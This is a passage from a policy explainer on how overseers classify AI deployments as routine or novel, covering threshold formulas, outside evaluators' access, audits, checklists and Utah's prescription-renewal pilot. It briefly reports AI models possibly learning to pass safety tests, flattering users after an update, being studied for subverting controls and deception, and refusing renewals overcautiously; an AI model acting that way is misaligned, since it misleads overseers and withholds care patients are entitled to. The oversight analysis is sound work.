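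The table assumes that reviewers work equally well however many cases they have. The strict screen sends them about 332 deployments and the lenient one about 135. If the longer queue made them rush, so that staging averted only a quarter of the loss instead of half, the strict screen's total would rise by about $119 million. An overseer who wants a stricter screen has to hire enough reviewers to handle the deployments it flags.

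Some deployments don't need screening. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that an imperfect test replaces the doctor's single threshold with two. If the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, even a positive result wouldn't justify treatment, and if it is above the upper one, the doctor should treat without waiting for a test.

Ignoring the cost of screening, the same calculation for the lenient screen gives thresholds of about 0.5% and 16%. A deployment with a chance of being novel below 0.5% should go straight to the checklist, and one with a chance above 16% should go straight to staged oversight. The imaginary hospital's prescription-renewal system would go straight to staged oversight, because nobody could seriously put its chance of being novel below 16%.

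### When the formula breaks down

The formula works only if L is finite. Suppose there is also a one-in-10,000 chance that a novel deployment will do $1 trillion of damage. That adds $100 million to L, and the cut-off falls from 4% to about 0.36%. If the chance is one in 1,000, the cut-off falls to 0.04%. No practical test could distinguish those two probabilities, yet the cut-offs they produce differ ninefold. If the possible loss has no limit, the cut-off falls to zero, and the overseer would have to stage every deployment with any chance of being novel.

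Overseers can sometimes solve this problem by limiting the loss before they classify, as Utah's acne pilot does with tight permissions. A rough estimate of L is then good enough. If nobody can limit the loss, even a small first stage might cause it. The overseer then has to decide whether to allow the deployment at all, and the formula doesn't cover that decision.

Even an ordinary loss can be hard to express in dollars. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* gives the example of a woman with a high genetic risk of breast cancer who is considering preventive removal of both breasts. She may know the probabilities fairly well and still be unable to quantify the psychological harm. Regulators offer little help, because according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major AI framework has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms.

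The other weak point is p. An assessor who wrote "p = 3%" for the risk of losing control of AI would be presenting a guess as a measurement. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk, and that companies report results on tests that their models may simply have learned to pass. She worries that people are planning to "verify" and "audit" claims before companies have made any that are precise enough to check.

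A range for p can reflect uncertainty better than a single number, and sometimes it is enough to make the decision. If every plausible value of p is above 4%, the overseer should stage the deployment. If p could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, the overseer can compare the two possible mistakes. Staging is the safer choice here, because it wastes $150,000 on average if p is really 1%, while using the checklist forgoes a net benefit of $800,000 if p is really 20%.

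The formula also treats p and L as independent, though assessors' unfamiliarity with a deployment can raise both. A deployment unlike any they have seen is more likely to be novel, and they are more likely to have overlooked the worst thing it could do. *The threshold model revisited* includes a version for cases where probabilities and outcomes depend on each other. An overseer without the data for that version can at least use a higher L for the strangest deployments.

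### Routine or novel by default

Overseers also need a rule for deployments they can't classify, and there may be many. When appliedAI tried to sort 106 systems under the draft EU law, it couldn't classify 40% of them.

Under one default, a deployment counts as routine unless someone shows it is novel. The EU's high-risk list works roughly like this, since a use that isn't listed is usually exempt from the high-risk requirements. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that lawmakers consider the risks of minimal-risk systems acceptable because the potential benefits are large enough, so the Act only encourages companies to follow the high-risk requirements.

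Under the opposite default, a deployment counts as novel unless somebody shows that it is routine. American regulation of medical devices is closer to this, because a device with no suitable predecessor starts in the highest risk class. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which examines whether the American drug and device regulator is a good model for overseeing general-purpose AI, points out that such regulators have long scrutinised new technologies rigorously.

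The argument over who should have to prove whether a product is safe is more than a century old. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts that in 1902 the American government chemist Harvey Wiley received federal money to test food preservatives such as formaldehyde on volunteers. Wiley became convinced that manufacturers should have to prove their products safe. Otherwise, the public has to pay for the research, and some people have to eat preservatives that may be harmful.

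The default also affects what suppliers reveal. If an undocumented deployment counts as routine, a supplier can get the checklist by saying nothing, whereas if it counts as novel, the supplier has a reason to find and publish error rates. The supplier is usually better placed to provide evidence than the overseer, who would have to prove novelty by showing that no such evidence exists.

The better default depends on how many of the unclear deployments are novel. Suppose the overseer can't classify 200 deployments, and 30 of them are novel. At the costs given earlier, treating all 200 as routine leads to $150 million in avoidable loss, while staging them all costs $40 million. If only five are novel, treating them all as routine leads to a $25 million loss, which is less than the cost of staging. But new products are harder to fit into existing categories, so unclear deployments are probably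 novel more often than other deployments.

That favours treating unclear cases as novel, though this default has a real drawback. A small clinic might use AI in a thoroughly familiar way but have no staff to assemble the evidence. The overseer can help by publishing a list of uses that already count as routine, with the settings and permissions the list assumes. It can also let an unclear deployment begin with a small first stage while it decides the classification, and set itself a deadline so that an overworked office can't hold up a useful product indefinitely.

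### Why the classifier's incentives matter

Two honest people can use the same formula and choose different cut-offs because they bear different costs. Suppose a hospital pays the whole $200,000 for staging but would bear only a tenth of the $10 million loss, with patients and insurers bearing the rest. For the hospital, L is $1 million and the cut-off is 40%. An official might have the opposite bias. If the official would be blamed for the whole loss but bore only a tenth of the cost of delay, their cut-off would be 0.4%.

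The hospital and its supplier still know the most about the deployment. The hospital knows what its staff do with the system and how often they override it, and the supplier knows how the model has changed. The EU relies on such knowledge. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, the Act's criteria are often so abstract that the provider or deployer has to assess part of the risk.

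A second reviewer inside the company is the cheapest way to correct the deployer's bias. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every consequential AI decision have a named owner and a challenger who contests it before it takes effect. The challenger's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going through. The company would record whether it accepted, overruled or ignored the challenge, and the public summary would omit the challenger's name so that junior staff can object safely.

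Companies can easily imitate this without changing anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn about challenges that staff record only after the decision, too late to affect it. They would judge the system mostly by how many decisions changed after a challenge.

A second reviewer could be very valuable in the portfolio. Suppose both reviewers perform like the lenient screen and make their mistakes independently, and the company stages any deployment that either one flags. Together they catch 48 of the 50 novel deployments and raise about 180 false alarms, and the total cost falls from $77 million to about $56 million, not counting the second reviewer's pay. But if both read the same misleading product description, they may miss the same deployments, and the second reviewer adds almost nothing. The second reviewer should therefore look at different evidence, perhaps by watching staff use the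 system.

### What outside evaluators gained in late 2026

Outside assessors have less reason to favour the company, but they can classify only what they can see. Until recently, developers often showed them a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that point could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, which an evaluator can't examine by testing the model alone.

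Anthropic has gone furthest in opening itself to outsiders. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The Ukrainian report *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (Syzov, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

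Those redactions mattered in METR's first long assessment under closer access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed employees about fifteen times, studied internal data and took no payment. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered an earlier pilot with four developers, had reported almost no redactions that were important to its conclusions. Readers therefore have to take more of METR's reasoning on trust than before, even though its evaluators have gained access.

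The same assessment included a kind of disagreement that is likely near any cut-off. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Both descriptions are accurate, but if a factor of two had been the trigger for a fuller assessment, Anthropic's wording would have suggested that none was needed.

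OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published in November, named four organisations that would work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests of behaviour such as deception. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

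In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and if it refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

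NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. None of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that the assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

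Those limits would matter a great deal for classification. Employees are more likely to mention an unexpected use of a model in a casual message than in a document prepared for assessors. The agreements concentrate on the developers' models and safeguards, so no one would learn from them that a hospital had begun using a model to renew prescriptions. Rosenbacke and colleagues also observe that outsiders at most AI companies can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything.

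### Supervisors and review boards

A government supervisor can have the power that outside evaluators lack. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes giving officials continuing access to companies' documents, meetings and staff, and the discretion to act on what they learn. They could start with informal advice and later delay a deployment or require changes to it. Bank supervisors already work similarly. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that the threat of punishment keeps supervisors from becoming "mere well-informed spectators" to a disaster.

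Discretion suits novel deployments because a supervisor can respond to ones that no list anticipated. A supervisor who visits several companies can also notice when something one company calls unprecedented is common elsewhere. But Wills acknowledges that supervisors may become too deferential to companies, especially those that can offer them much higher salaries. They may also decide arbitrarily, block useful innovations or leave companies unsure how to comply. Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, concludes that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim. That condition may hold for a few leading AI developers, but it is much less likely to hold for thousands of hospitals.

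The Cato Institute describes a system in which accredited private evaluators would test and monitor the most advanced models. A self-regulatory organisation could demand repairs or recommend that a model lose its certificate. A federal agency would make the final decision when the outcome could prevent a company from deploying a model.

Review boards would limit arbitrary decisions in a different way, because they would have to explain each decision and follow it in later cases. Legal Theory Blog's *Llopis, Prastacos & Vonortas on Review Boards for AI* summarises a proposal by Antonio Llopis, Gregory Prastacos and Nicholas Vonortas that draws on the American drug regulator and the boards that approve research on human subjects. They would keep the risk tiers of the EU's AI Act but replace its written classification criteria with expert decisions that become precedents. They argue that this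 approach let medical regulators deal with technologies nobody could have foreseen when the system began, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

They would also extend the protections of medical research to everyone an AI system affects, including people who never use it. For the hospital's message sorter, these protections would cover the patient at the bottom of the queue as well as the nurse using the software.

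The proposal sorts AI by risk, but a board could build precedents about novelty in the same way. It might decide that the message sorter is novel because nobody has measured how often it ranks an urgent message too low. The next hospital could then see what evidence would change that decision. After several hospitals measured the error, the board could class similar sorters as routine and list the settings and permissions the new precedent covers. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest that the EU's medical device rules may have more detailed criteria than the AI Act because regulators had decades of practice with an earlier law. Building precedents would be one way to gain similar practice with AI.

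Precedents can drift if each new deployment only has to resemble the one before it, as happened with chains of medical devices. A board should therefore compare a new deployment with one it has fully examined, and reopen a precedent when the models behind it have changed. Boards can also be slow. Eto, Miller, Lifson and colleagues (2026) write that traditional research review boards struggle to keep pace with AI in healthcare, which can lead to delays and gaps in risk assessment. A board would work best if it saw only the unclear deployments and those likely to set a precedent.

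| Classifier | What it knows best | Likely bias | Can it hold up a deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Its staff, setting and actual use | Towards routine, to save money | Yes, its own |
| Second internal reviewer | Much the same, and company plans | Towards colleagues' views | Only if the company allows it |
| Outside assessor | Testing, and other companies' systems | Towards keeping its access | Usually not |
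| Supervisor | Confidential information from several companies | Towards industry, or towards caution | Yes, with legal powers |
| Review board | Earlier cases and the reasons for them | Towards familiar categories | Yes, if the law requires its approval |

For most deployments, the deployer could propose a class and supply the evidence, and a second reviewer could challenge the proposal. An outsider would take over the classification when the potential loss was large or the evidence unclear. This uses the deployer's knowledge without letting the deployer apply its 40% cut-off to the dangerous cases.

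### Auditing the routine pile

None of these arrangements shows how many novel deployments are wrongly classed as routine. To find out, an overseer has to audit a random sample of the deployments classed as routine, and the auditors shouldn't see the first classifier's reasoning.

In the portfolio, the lenient screen sends 865 deployments to the checklist, and ten of them are novel. That is about 1.2%. A standard formula gives the number of audits needed to estimate such a share:

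n₀ = 1.96² × q × (1 − q) / d²

Here q is the expected share, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a margin of one percentage point, n₀ is about 439. Because there are only 865 deployments to choose from, the overseer can reduce the number:

n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1) / 865) ≈ 292

A margin of one percentage point is almost nine of the 865 deployments, so after 292 audits the overseer would typically know only that the screen had missed between about one and 19. Staged oversight would later confirm the 40 novel deployments that the screen caught, so the miss rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. Narrowing that range to between 9% and 29% would take about 430 audits, or half of the 865. These figures are approximations, and an exact method would give a somewhat lopsided range because there are so few missed deployments.

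An audit that finds no misses is also less reassuring than it looks. If the overseer audited 300 of the 865 deployments and found nothing novel, the rest could still include as many as seven missed ones, at 95% confidence. A small regulator with 50 deployments can't usefully measure its miss rate, so several regulators might need to pool their audits.

An overseer can find more of the missed deployments by auditing where they are likely to be. Suppose 150 of the 865 only just passed the screen, and eight of the ten missed deployments are among them. Auditing all 150, plus 50 of the others at random, would find those eight with fewer audits than before. The random audits are still necessary because without them the overseer would never learn about a kind of novelty that the screen doesn't detect at all.

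Audits also prevent harm directly if they happen early enough. In this example, an accurate audit of a randomly chosen deployment classified as routine has a 1.2% chance of finding that it is actually novel, and moving that deployment to staged oversight saves $4.8 million after the cost of staging. An audit is therefore worth about $55,000 on average. If it costs less than that, the overseer should audit as many deployments as its qualified auditors can handle.

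## Writing and running a checklist for routine deployments

A hospital can correctly classify a deployment as routine and still run it badly. A checklist helps busy people remember steps they already know are important, and gives an inspector specific items to check. It can't reveal a failure its writers never thought of, and it achieves little if people tick the boxes without doing the work. The best evidence on how well checklists work comes from operating theatres.

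### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the room. Most of the items are ordinary, such as confirming the patient's identity and the surgical site, checking that the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour, and counting the sponges.

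Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the list in eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before introducing the list and 3,955 after. The share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

The researchers also tracked six of the safety steps. Teams completed all six for 34.2% of patients before adopting the checklist and 56.7% afterwards, so they still missed at least one step for more than 40% of patients.

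Results at two of the hospitals point to different reasons for the improvement. At one, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, as one would expect if the list had fixed a known fault. At the other, teams already carried out all six steps for 94% of patients and continued to do so, yet complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The list also made teams pause, introduce themselves and discuss the operation, which may have helped. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). The study had no comparison group, so we can't separate these explanations from each other or from chance.

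### The rollout across Ontario

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

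The checklist may still have helped a little. The results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, but not with the near-halving in the earlier study. Ontario's patients were at lower risk, since about 60% of the procedures were day surgery, but this doesn't explain much of the difference between the studies. Among patients who stayed in hospital, deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which wasn't statistically significant either.

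How hospitals introduced the list may be a better explanation. In the 2009 study, a local researcher led the work at each hospital, staff learned where their hospital was falling short, and the study's leaders visited every site. Most Ontario hospitals ran some kind of education programme, but the province didn't require formal team training, and 37 of the 101 hospitals started in the same month. *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist* contrasts Ontario with South Carolina, where a sustained statewide programme reduced mortality by 22%.

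Staff may also have skipped the steps. Ontario's hospitals reported using the list in at least 98% of operations, but Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted that figure, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists and found that teams went through the list inconsistently and often recorded it as complete when it wasn't (*Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, 2014).

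Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a compulsory checklist for only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell only for patients whose checklist was fully completed. But staff probably skipped more steps in emergencies, when patients were already more likely to die, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of finishing the checklist.

*Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* suggests that teams may also skip items because they consider an operation "routine". The researchers couldn't test this because they had no data on how complex each case was. Even so, a hospital that tells staff an AI tool is routine should expect some of them to check it less carefully.

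### Whether AI forms change decisions

Researchers know much less about AI checklists. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. Companies increasingly use toolkits, guidelines and documentation, but often lack versions that fit a particular product. Only two of the studies ran controlled experiments. Most relied on interviews, which are a poor way to find out whether a form prevented harm.

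A clear recent case, also from Ontario, involves AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and write the notes. They are much like the imaginary hospital's letter drafter. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 suppliers of these systems, and the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the agency chose them.

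Supply Ontario gave every supplier the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals checked the resulting notes. All 20 approved systems made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, nine invented information, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test.

These results had little influence on the decision. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 available points, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159. A supplier needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for any criterion. It could have scored zero for accuracy, security and control of bias and still earned up to 437 points.

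Suppliers also vouched for much of their own compliance. Eleven of the 20 provided no outside security report. All of them produced their test notes offline, so they could have run each recording several times and picked the best result. Supply Ontario has agreed to set minimum scores in future but rejects the auditor's advice to give accuracy and security more weight.

Canadian federal departments that automate administrative decisions must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about precautions. The risk score, out of 169, puts a system in one of four levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements for outside review and human involvement.

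But a small difference in the answers can change a system's impact level. If a department gets at least 80% of the 77 points for precautions, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score. Suppose a system has 90 risk points, or 53%, which puts it in Level III ("high impact"). With 61 points for precautions, it stays in Level III. With 62, its risk score falls to 76.5, or about 45%, and it drops to Level II ("moderate impact").

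A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so a system can look safer the less the department knows about it. This is the opposite of treating unclear deployments as novel. The department has to produce supporting documents only if asked.

The form can miss effects that matter to the public. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026) compared visa applicants' Reddit posts with the published assessment of a system that sorts visitor visa applications by risk. Waiting and uncertainty were a large part of the applicants' experience, but the assessment didn't adequately capture them. Reddit users may not be typical applicants, but the finding may still be relevant to the hospital's message sorter, which would also make some people wait.

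Public registers have similar gaps. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) studied all 409 entries in the Canadian government's first AI register. The entries describe the technology but leave out much of the training, judgement and uncertainty involved in using it. The researchers warn that such registers could turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise". They examined the entries, not the departments' decisions, so they can't say how often this has happened.

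People also tend to fill in the parts of a form they find easiest. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) cites a study of the documents developers publish with their models on Hugging Face, which found that developers often prioritised training details and neglected evaluation results, which would be more useful to a hospital. Errors made early in a form can also affect later steps. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examines online questionnaires that help companies work out their legal duties, one of which had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. A wrong result could lead a company to build weaker safeguards.

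### A checklist for the hospital's letters

The hospital can avoid many of these problems by asking for test results instead of assurances. Its tool drafts letters from written notes, so it doesn't have to transcribe speech and may make fewer errors than Ontario's scribes. But the kinds of error are probably similar, so most of the known failures below come from the Ontario audit. The numerical limits are illustrative.

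| Requirement | Known failure | Check | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A clinician reads and signs every letter | Ontario didn't require doctors to confirm in the software that they had reviewed a note | Try to send an unsigned test letter; watch clinicians at work | Head of outpatient clinics |
| 2. At most one signed letter in 200 has a wrong drug or dose | 12 of 20 scribes recorded the wrong drug | Compare 150 letters a month with the notes | Chief pharmacist |
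| 3. At most one signed letter in 100 has an invented finding, test or referral | Nine of 20 scribes invented information | Trace every statement in 50 letters a month to the notes | Clinical audit manager |
| 4. At most one signed letter in 100 omits a diagnosis or warning | 17 of 20 scribes missed mental health details | List the important facts in the notes for the same 50 letters, then look for them | Clinical audit manager |
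| 5. The model passes the hospital's own accuracy test before use | Ontario set no minimum score for accuracy | Staff run 200 sample notes themselves | Clinical software lead |
| 6. Only the approved model version runs | An update made GPT-4o flatter its users | Compare the version in the daily log with the approval | IT manager |
| 7. The tool can only create drafts | Some scribes suggested blood tests and referrals that nobody had mentioned | Try to send a letter and order a test from the tool's account | IT manager |
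| 8. Patient data stays on approved systems, and only current staff have access | An unapproved tool sent patient information to an Ontario hospital's former staff | Compare user accounts with the staff list each month | Privacy officer |
| 9. The supplier has an outside security report less than a year old | 11 of 20 suppliers provided none | Read the report and follow up any problems | Security officer |
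| 10. Staff who report an error get a reply within five working days | Most test calls to New York's hotline never reached the department enforcing its hiring-software law | Submit a test report each month | Patient safety manager |

Each item has to pass by itself, unlike in Ontario, where a supplier could make up for inaccurate notes by having an office in the province. At the hospital, a failure on item 1, 2 or 7 should stop the tool until someone fixes the problem. For the other items, the owner could have a short deadline to fix it.

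The pharmacist checks more letters than the audit manager because the limit for drug errors is stricter. Even if every letter in the sample is correct, the pharmacist needs to check about 600 to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below one in 200. That takes four months at 150 letters a month, but it would take a year at 50 a month, and the supplier might have replaced the model by then.

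Only the first item adds work to every letter, and clinicians are the most likely to start skipping steps. The hospital could introduce the list the way that seemed to help surgeons, by showing clinicians errors from their own clinic's drafts and letting them suggest changes. A cardiology clinic, for example, might want a separate check on blood thinners.

### Testing whether the answers are true

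The hospital could tick off all ten items without doing the work. In The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes a way to test for this. An examiner picks one recent decision that AI influenced, and the organisation has to reconstruct it from its records within a set time. Bouzoukas suggests starting with 72 hours for some kinds of work.

Suppose the hospital's privacy officer picks a random letter from three weeks ago. The clinic would have to produce four kinds of record:

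- **What happened:** the model's draft, the clinician's edits and the signed letter, with the time of each.
- **What was running:** the model version, its standing instructions and the approval for its latest change.
- **What the model relied on:** the clinician's notes and any medication list, including where the list came from.
- **Who was responsible:** the clinician who reviewed the letter, the checks that staff carried out that month, and any changes they made afterwards.

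The clinic might find everything except the draft, because the software overwrites it when the clinician starts editing. The hospital could show that the clinician signed the letter at 4:42 pm, but not whether they corrected a wrong dose or just clicked "approve". Bouzoukas would treat this as a weakness to fix and retest, without assuming that anyone had done wrong. The hospital could fix it by keeping each draft for a year.

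Reconstructing one case can expose missing records, but it can't show how often letters are wrong. Complete records can also be false, as the interviews with surgical staff suggest. The hospital therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on what staff write down. The log might show that a clinician signed a two-page letter six seconds after opening it, and an observer in the clinic could see whether people compare drafts with the notes.

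The hospital could also plant errors. Over three months, it might put 20 drafts for fictional patients into clinicians' queues, each with one wrong drug, and block the software from sending them. If clinicians catch 14, their catch rate is 70%, though with so few drafts the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. If 2% of real drafts contain a wrong drug, a 70% catch rate would leave an error in 0.6% of signed letters, or nearly two a week. Even with a clinician signing every letter, that would exceed the limit in item 2.

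### What ends routine status

The checklist is valid only while the deployment resembles the one the hospital assessed. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments to update their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. It also suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle many cases. The hospital needs more specific triggers for reassessment, like those in the EU's Code but covering ordinary harm to patients. The table applies six such triggers to the hospital's move from drafting letters to sorting messages.

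| What ends routine status | Signal | Does the move to message sorting set it off? |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | The version in the daily log differs from the approved one | No, the model is the same |
| New permissions | The tool's account gains access to new data or can take a new action | Yes, it gains access to the patient inbox and decides the reading order |
| A new user group | Staff or patients from outside the two approved clinics appear in the log | Yes, patients across the hospital write the messages and nurses read the results |
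| A jump in volume | The weekly count exceeds 600, twice the approved level | Yes, it rises from 300 letters to 5,000 messages |
| An unexplained incident | The patient safety manager can't explain an error within ten working days | Not before launch; the first might be an urgent message that nobody read in time |
| An expiry date | Twelve months have passed since approval | Possibly, because the hospital adds sorting about a year after letters |

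Three of the six triggers would reveal the move before or soon after it happened, even though the model stayed the same. The permissions trigger is the most useful because the IT manager has to connect the tool to the inbox before it can sort anything. If the hospital blocks new connections until someone has classified the new use, someone will notice the change before any patient has to wait in a badly ranked queue.

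The volume trigger is a useful backup, but the hospital has to count all its use of the model. If the IT department created a separate account for message sorting, the letter tool's log would still show 300 letters a week. The supplier's monthly bill would show the increase, because it covers both accounts. The hospital should also compare each week's count with the approved level rather than with the previous month, or steady growth of 10% a month would never set off the trigger.

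Counting cases isn't enough, though. When the hospital later starts renewing prescriptions, it will handle only 400 a week, below the limit of 600, so only the change in permissions and the new pharmacy link will make the danger obvious.

A new model version doesn't always require a full review. The hospital can keep the old version running while its staff repeat the test in item 5, then approve the new one for letters if it passes. The hospital should decide beforehand which updates qualify for this shorter process, as with the change plans that American regulators approve for medical devices. If the supplier withdraws the old version without warning, clinicians can write their own letters for a few days.

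An incident ends routine status only if nobody can explain it. When a letter names the wrong drug and the pharmacist finds that the model confused two similar names, the hospital already has a check for that error and can count it against its limit. But the hospital no longer understands how the tool fails if a letter contains another patient's diagnosis and nobody knows how it got there.

The expiry date catches gradual changes that none of the other signals would reveal, such as clinicians reading drafts less carefully each month. By that date, the hospital should have to use the year's error rates and reconstructions to show again that the deployment is routine. If it doesn't, the tool should stop.

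Each signal also needs a person responsible for watching it. The Auditor General of Ontario found that the ministry in charge of government AI had not yet decided who would track projects after endorsement, or set guidelines and timelines for doing so. At the hospital, the IT manager could watch versions, permissions, users and volume, and the patient safety manager could handle incidents and the expiry date.

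When a trigger is met, the hospital should pause the change and, if possible, keep the rest of the deployment running. Clinicians could keep using the letter tool under its ten-item checklist while someone classified the message sorter.

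## Running staged oversight for novel deployments

The hospital's third use of its model, renewing prescriptions without a doctor's signature, should go through staged oversight. Before the first patient uses the system, the overseer has to limit how many people it can hurt, choose what to measure, and decide which results would allow it to advance or require it to stop. After each stage, the overseer reviews the evidence and expands the deployment, keeps it where it is, or withdraws it.

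### Limiting exposure

Utah's renewal pilot with Doctronic is the closest real example. State law allows such a test only if its "scale, scope, and duration" are limited based on risk assessments, according to FindLaw's *Utah Code Title 13. Commerce and Trade § 13-72-303*. The state and the company signed their terms in October 2025, and the text is public as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It has three phases:

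1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every decision before the pharmacy receives anything.
2. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

At every stage, the system can renew only drugs on an agreed list, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of refills. The agreement lasts 12 months, and the state can end it at any time for any reason.

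The agreement doesn't explain why the first phase covers 250 patients. An overseer could work out a limit from the harm it is willing to risk:

largest stage = acceptable number of harmful errors / (pessimistic error rate × share of errors that cause harm)

Suppose the hospital will risk one harmful renewal per stage. It thinks the system could be seriously wrong 2% of the time, and it expects doctors to catch nine in ten of those errors. The stage can then include 500 renewals, compared with only 50 if doctors weren't checking them.

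### Choosing what to measure

The first-phase measures in the Doctronic agreement include how often the AI approves a request, how often doctors agree with its decision, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Later phases add patient satisfaction and how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor. Most of these measure how smoothly the service runs. The approval rate is a poor measure of safety, because a system can raise it by approving requests it should refuse.

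Agreement with doctors is a more useful measure. In the pilot's first five months, Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two supported the renewal 97% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare. Doctors considered 31% of the AI's refusals to renew overly cautious.

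The AI recommended renewal in 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would question about 65 of those recommendations, and about 22 would have neither doctor's support. The AI would also send about 87 patients to a doctor unnecessarily. Those patients lose some time, but a wrong renewal could put someone in hospital, so an overseer should count the two kinds of error separately.

The 97% agreement rate is biased upward because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first disagreed with the AI, which could raise the rate but not lower it. The second doctor should also see a random sample of the cases where the first agreed. Both doctors judged the renewals on the information the AI had gathered, so if it missed a patient's failing kidneys, all three could agree on the wrong answer.

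Perfect agreement is also unrealistic. According to slides the State of Utah prepared for the medical board, doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two good doctors agree on only 91% of renewals, even a faultless system would be unlikely to match either of them 98% of the time.

Serious errors are therefore a better basis for deciding whether to advance. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its system and its doctors reported in about the first three months above "minor-to-moderate" risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents in that time. Outside testers did find potential weaknesses that someone could exploit through deliberate misuse. The office also had no robust evidence yet that patients benefited, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

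### What a clean record proves

A stage without a serious error is encouraging, but it may prove less than people expect. If a system fails at rate p and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

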